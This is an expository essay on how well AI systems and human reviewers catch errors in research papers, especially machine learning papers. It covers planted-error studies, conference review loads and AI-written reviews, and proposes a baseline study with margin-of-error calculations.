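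The share also varies with the type of error, which an average hides. Skepthical, an AI reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, caught 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 47% of the errors in how authors described the work they cited. No other system caught more than 27% of the citation errors. A clean report from one of those systems is weak evidence that a paper describes its cited work correctly. For omissions like the seven in Litvak's test, a clean report from all 11 systems would have been no evidence that the paper was complete.

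The experts rated a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive than of the best human reviewer's. Yet on PeerReview Bench, GPT-5.2 raised only 32% of the human criticisms that the experts had rated fully positive, and the best system raised 45%. A human reviewer would probably not have done much better, since reviewers seldom repeat one another's points. The models are therefore competitive with human reviewers, although neither group is thorough.

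A high detection rate would not answer the second question by itself. Nguyen and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, and users of their public review tool would probably agree, since 109 of the 283 comments they voted down were false alarms and another 49 were trivial complaints. Authors who keep finding the tool wrong may stop reading before they reach an important comment.

A system can still be worth using if it catches fewer errors than reviewers do. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, caught only 57 of Litvak's errors, but it caught more of the ones the best model missed than any other system did. An editor who already has two reviews needs to know how many errors a system would catch that the reviewers missed, and can't work that out from the system's average and the reviewers' average.

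Replacing reviewers with a model also carries the risk that different journals will miss the same errors, which detection rates do not measure. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of the pairs they compared, against about 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviews were shorter, which accounts for part of the gap but probably not all of it. When a rejected paper goes to another journal now, new reviewers may notice what the first ones missed. If both journals relied on the same model, it would probably miss the same errors each time.

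## What the figures can and cannot say about machine learning research

Most tests of AI reviewers have used machine learning papers, as Zubeldia and colleagues point out, while the journal experiments on human reviewers used mainly medical ones. Comparing the two sets of results assumes that people catch about as many errors in a machine learning paper as the BMJ's reviewers caught in a clinical trial report. There are several reasons to doubt this. Some suggest that people catch more errors in machine learning papers, and others that they catch fewer.

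### Faults that the paper does not show

In a typical machine learning experiment, researchers train a model on one set of examples and test it on another. The two sets, known as splits, must not overlap. A model trained on the test examples can score well by memorizing them, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on new ones.

Sometimes a reader can find this fault in the text. In an example from Alharbi, the original paper read "we train on distinct splits with no overlap", and the altered version read "we train and evaluate on the same split". Another section of the altered version still described the separate splits. A reviewer could catch the error by knowing the rule against testing on training data, or just by noticing that the two passages disagree.

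The same kind of fault can also be in the code and leave no trace in the paper. *UMLAUT* (Schoop, Huang and Hartmann, 2021) planted one in a short program that trains a model to recognise images. The program checked the model's progress on the first 100 training images instead of on images held back from training, and it ran without any error message. Researchers who made this mistake would sincerely write that they had kept the images separate, and a reviewer who received only the paper would see nothing to object to.

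A training log, which records the model's scores during training, might reveal the mistake. Schoop and colleagues built a debugging tool that warns the user when a model scores higher on the held-back images than on its training images, because this may mean that the two sets overlap. Logs can also show that a team ran an experiment ten times and reported only the best run. A paper normally gives just the final scores.

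*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides the checking of computational research into three jobs: checking the code, the data, and whether the reported result follows from the code. A reviewer who has only the paper can't do any of these properly.

Reviewers of medical trials have a similar problem, since they don't see the patients' records. But no BMJ reviewer could have rerun the trial, whereas machine learning researchers can often share nearly everything they did as computer files. So in machine learning, it is a practical question how many errors reviewers would catch if they had the code. The journal experiments didn't measure this, because their reviewers had only a manuscript.

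### Conference reviewing

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, which review all their submissions at once. According to Alharbi, the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,814 submissions and needed about 80,000 reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to AAAI, another large AI conference, doubled in a year to more than 30,000. The organisers recruited over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Biswas and colleagues write that reviewers have more papers each and less time to read them, and that some may have little experience.

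The reviewers in the BMJ training trial had three weeks for each paper and had volunteered for the study. An overloaded conference reviewer would probably be less thorough. But the BMJ reviewers were mostly reading outside their specialty, and a conference reviewer may know the subject better. Nobody has measured how far these differences cancel out.

Conferences also use more reviewers. ICLR's figures work out to about four reviews per paper, twice the usual number at a medical journal, so the group could catch more errors even if each reviewer caught fewer. By the simple pooling formula, two reviewers who each catch 29% of the errors would together catch about half, and four who each catch 20% would together catch 59%. The formula overstates both totals, but a low rate for individual conference reviewers still would not prove that conferences let more errors through.

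### Judging a paper and finding a bug

People who want a human baseline for machine learning may be interested in either refereeing or debugging. A referee decides whether a finished paper deserves publication and may stop after finding one fatal flaw. A researcher who is debugging already knows that something has gone wrong with an experiment and has to find out why, but can change a line of code and run the program again to see whether the problem goes away.

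Schoop and colleagues measured people on the second task. They recruited 15 people, almost all graduate students, who knew some machine learning but were not experts. Each participant had 15 minutes to debug a program of fewer than 35 lines with three planted bugs. Without the debugging tool, participants found an average of 1.8 of the three bugs, or 60%. (With it they found 2.8, but the planted bugs were all of kinds the tool checks for.)

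That is about twice the BMJ reviewers' rate, although the participants were students who had 15 minutes. The sample is small, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 40% to 80%, but even 40% is higher than any average in the BMJ trial. The easier task explains this much better than any difference in ability. The participants knew that the program contained several bugs and that a correct version would reach an accuracy of about 77%. They could run the program in under a minute and search the web for help. In a real project, the code may be thousands of lines long and a single training run may take days.

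The BMJ's 29% would be a poor baseline for an AI system that debugs experiments, and the students' 60% would be a poor one for an AI referee. Neither figure is much evidence about how often people catch faults that make results look better than they are. A researcher whose model fails to learn will look for the cause, but one whose test score is too high because the training and test data overlap has little reason to look, since the result seems like a success.

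### Planted errors in computer science papers

Several teams have planted errors in machine learning or other computer science papers and given them to AI systems. *An Exploratory Study on Using Large Language Models for Paper Reviewing* (2023), by Liu and Shah, reported an early test in which GPT-4 caught 7 of 13 errors. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old.

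*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Language models inserted 713 errors, one per altered paper, each meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5 did best, locating 39.1% of the errors when it could list up to ten suspect passages and 19.2% when only its first three counted. A model got credit for pointing to the right passage even if it did not explain what was wrong.

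Those rates would have been higher if Xi and colleagues had kept all the errors they generated. They discarded an error if it seemed too easy or if the model that wrote it could find it in the altered paper. They kept only about 7% of the errors GPT-5 wrote. GPT-5's 39.1% is therefore its rate on unusually hard errors, and human reviewers might also have done badly on them.

In AAAI's 2026 review process, 22,977 papers each received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas and colleagues built a test for the AI reviewer, called SPECS, by planting 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system, which examines a paper in several stages and can run code and search the web, caught 63.9% of the errors, while a single prompt to a model caught 42.9%. The full system did best on technical errors (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance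 and its relation to earlier research (45%).

In Alharbi's audit, which used ICLR 2026 submissions, the two older models did much worse, catching 12.1% of the errors in an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check. Under the ordinary instructions, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls as a model gets deeper when the tables show it rising. The models caught fewer errors when given the papers' figures as well as the text.

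Zubeldia and colleagues planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning preprints, all posted on one day in July 2026. GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions caught 81.1%, the highest rate in any of these tests. On the clean copies, it made 69 definite complaints, and nine of them (13%) were clearly false. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught 63.9%. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant, and nobody had removed the ones that models found easy, so these rates don't conflict with GPT-5's 39.1% on the harder errors in FLAWS.

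| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah | Short papers written for the test | 13 | 54% |
| Xi and colleagues | Accepted machine learning papers | 713 | 39% (best of five models) |
| Biswas and colleagues | Accepted AI papers | 783 | 64% (full system) |
| Alharbi | ICLR 2026 submissions | 145 | 22% (two models, told to cross-check) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning preprints | 180 | 81% (best of eleven systems) |

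None of these five tests gave human reviewers the same planted errors. Xi and colleagues inspected 118 of their inserted errors and accepted 110 as genuine, but they already knew where the errors were, so this didn't test whether people could find them. Alharbi had scores from ICLR's human reviewers, but only for the unaltered papers. Outside peer review, *Research sabotage in ML codebases* reports that people with AI help ranked the right fix first for 38% of altered research codebases, compared with 42% for the best AI system.

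The BMJ reviewers' detection rate of 29% is well above the result of Alharbi's audit and well below GPT-5.5's result on the preprints. We can't tell from either comparison whether a machine learning researcher would have caught more of those errors than the models did.

Some of the AI results, like the human ones, depend on which detected errors end up in the final review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a small AI reviewer that keeps a log as it reads. It caught 27% of the errors in 115 papers with one planted error each, and some of the errors counted as missed were in its log but not in its final review. In the SPECS test, the stage that looked for errors about significance caught 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%. Researchers can check an AI system's log for errors it left out of its review, but the journal experiments have no such record for human reviewers.

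### What conference reviewers let through

There is some evidence about human reviewing in machine learning, but it comes from errors that remained after review. *To Err Is Human* used an AI checker on 2,500 published papers from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and numbers that don't match, and reported an average of 4.7 per paper. Only 19 papers had no reported mistakes.

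Most of the mistakes were minor. But the checker reported at least one mistake that could affect how readers understand or use the results in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. One ICLR paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. A reviewer could have caught that only by knowing the dataset or looking it up.

The true number of errors per paper may be higher than the 4.7 the checker flagged. People confirmed 83% of the flagged errors they checked, so about 3.9 of the 4.7 are probably genuine. If the checker catches 60% of natural errors, as it did with planted ones, the average paper contains about 6.5 errors. This estimate is rough because the researchers planted errors in only five papers, all of which they had helped to write.

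Even an exact count of the mistakes in published papers would not give a detection rate for reviewers, because it would leave out the mistakes that reviewers caught and authors corrected before publication. Suppose that published papers contain an average of 6.5 mistakes each. The detection rate would be 38% if reviewers had already caught four others per paper, but 13% if they had caught only one.

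The average number of reported mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Possible causes include overloaded reviewers, more complicated papers and more hurried writing. Longer appendices don't explain all of the rise, because the average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

Researchers could learn more by comparing reviewers' reports with the manuscripts they read, but those manuscripts are hard to get. For papers that ICLR accepted in 2026, the public version is the final one, in which the authors may have fixed whatever the reviewers pointed out. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for copies saved during the review period and recovered 16.

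In the AAAI pilot, authors and committee members rated human and AI reviews of real submissions, filling in 5,834 questionnaires that each covered one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own. Of the committee members who answered, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

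These opinions come from people who chose to respond and who knew which reviews came from the AI system. They are some evidence that conference reviewers report fewer technical errors than a good AI system does, but they don't measure what share of the errors either one caught.

### Reviews that people did not write

To measure conference reviewers, one could plant errors in a few submissions and count how many the official reviews mention, as Godlee's team did at the BMJ. This would raise ethical problems, because careers depend on the conference's decisions. Some of the reviews would also no longer be written by people, so the count would not measure human reviewers alone.

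*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences held after ChatGPT appeared. The share has probably grown since. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, judged about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews to be entirely AI-written.

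Such estimates depend on the detector's accuracy. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2024) tested several detectors on real conference reviews written before ChatGPT and on AI-written reviews of the same papers. None could reliably identify the AI-written reviews without also flagging many human-written ones. Newer detectors may be better, but even modest error rates would change the estimate. If a detector flagged every AI-written review and 5% of the human ones, a reported 21% would mean a true share of about 17%. If it missed some AI-written reviews, the true share could be higher than 21%.

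A mixture of human and AI reviews would give a misleading baseline for human reviewers. Suppose that people catch 25% of the planted errors and that AI systems write 21% of the reviews. The average will be 32% if those systems catch 60% of the errors, which overstates the human rate, and 22% if they catch only 12%, which understates it. Removing reviews flagged as AI-written would help only as far as the detector is accurate, and it would not remove reviews by people who asked a model for a list of problems and then wrote the report themselves.

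### A study that would give a baseline

Researchers could get a better figure by recruiting reviewers for a separate study. They might ask 50 people who have recently reviewed for a machine learning conference to examine one research project each. Each reviewer would receive the paper, the code, the training logs and a computer for rerunning small parts of the experiment. Reviewers would have a fixed time, perhaps four hours, and would work under supervision so the researchers would know whether anyone used AI.

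Each project would contain four planted errors, two visible in the text and two visible only in the code or logs. The low number would make the projects more like real work. The AI systems would later receive the same files and instructions.

The BMJ's researchers had to use their own judgement to decide which errors were major. In machine learning, experimenters can instead run the code with and without the planted error and see whether the main result changes. They could then define a major coding error as one that overturns the paper's finding, and anyone with the files could check their grading.

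The study would also need clean copies with carefully checked code to count false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, an AI auditor objected to some code that had passed all its tests. The researchers read 20 of those objections and found that some pointed to real differences between the code and its description, and others to contradictions in the instructions. A complaint about a supposedly clean project may also be correct, so someone would have to read each complaint before counting it as a false alarm.

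Fifty reviewers with four errors each would give 200 chances to catch an error. If the true detection rate is 30% and the chances are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 percentage points. But a careful reviewer is likely to catch several errors and a hurried one none, so the four results from one person are not independent. If they correlate at 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, and the margin becomes about 8 points. The spread of scores on the first paper in the BMJ trial implies a correlation of roughly 0.12, so 0.2 is a fairly cautious assumption.

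Recruiting more reviewers would reduce the margin of error more than planting more errors would. If the correlation stayed the same, going from four errors per project to nine would reduce the margin only from 8 points to 7, while doubling the reviewers would reduce it to less than 6. Letting half of the 50 reviewers use AI would also test whether it helps them catch errors, but the margin for each half would be about 11 points.

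These margins account only for differences between reviewers, not between errors. If all 50 people examined the same project, the researchers would know fairly well how often reviewers catch those four errors but very little about any others. It would be better to use 25 projects with different errors and have two people examine each. An AI system would then be tested on 100 different errors. If it caught 60% of them, its margin would be about 10 points, so the study could easily confirm a lead of 30 points over the human reviewers but not a lead of five.

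The study would also show how often reviewers miss errors that are only in the code. Each reviewer would get two errors in the text and two in the code, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for either catch rate. If reviewers caught 40% of the errors in the text and 15% of those in the code, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.
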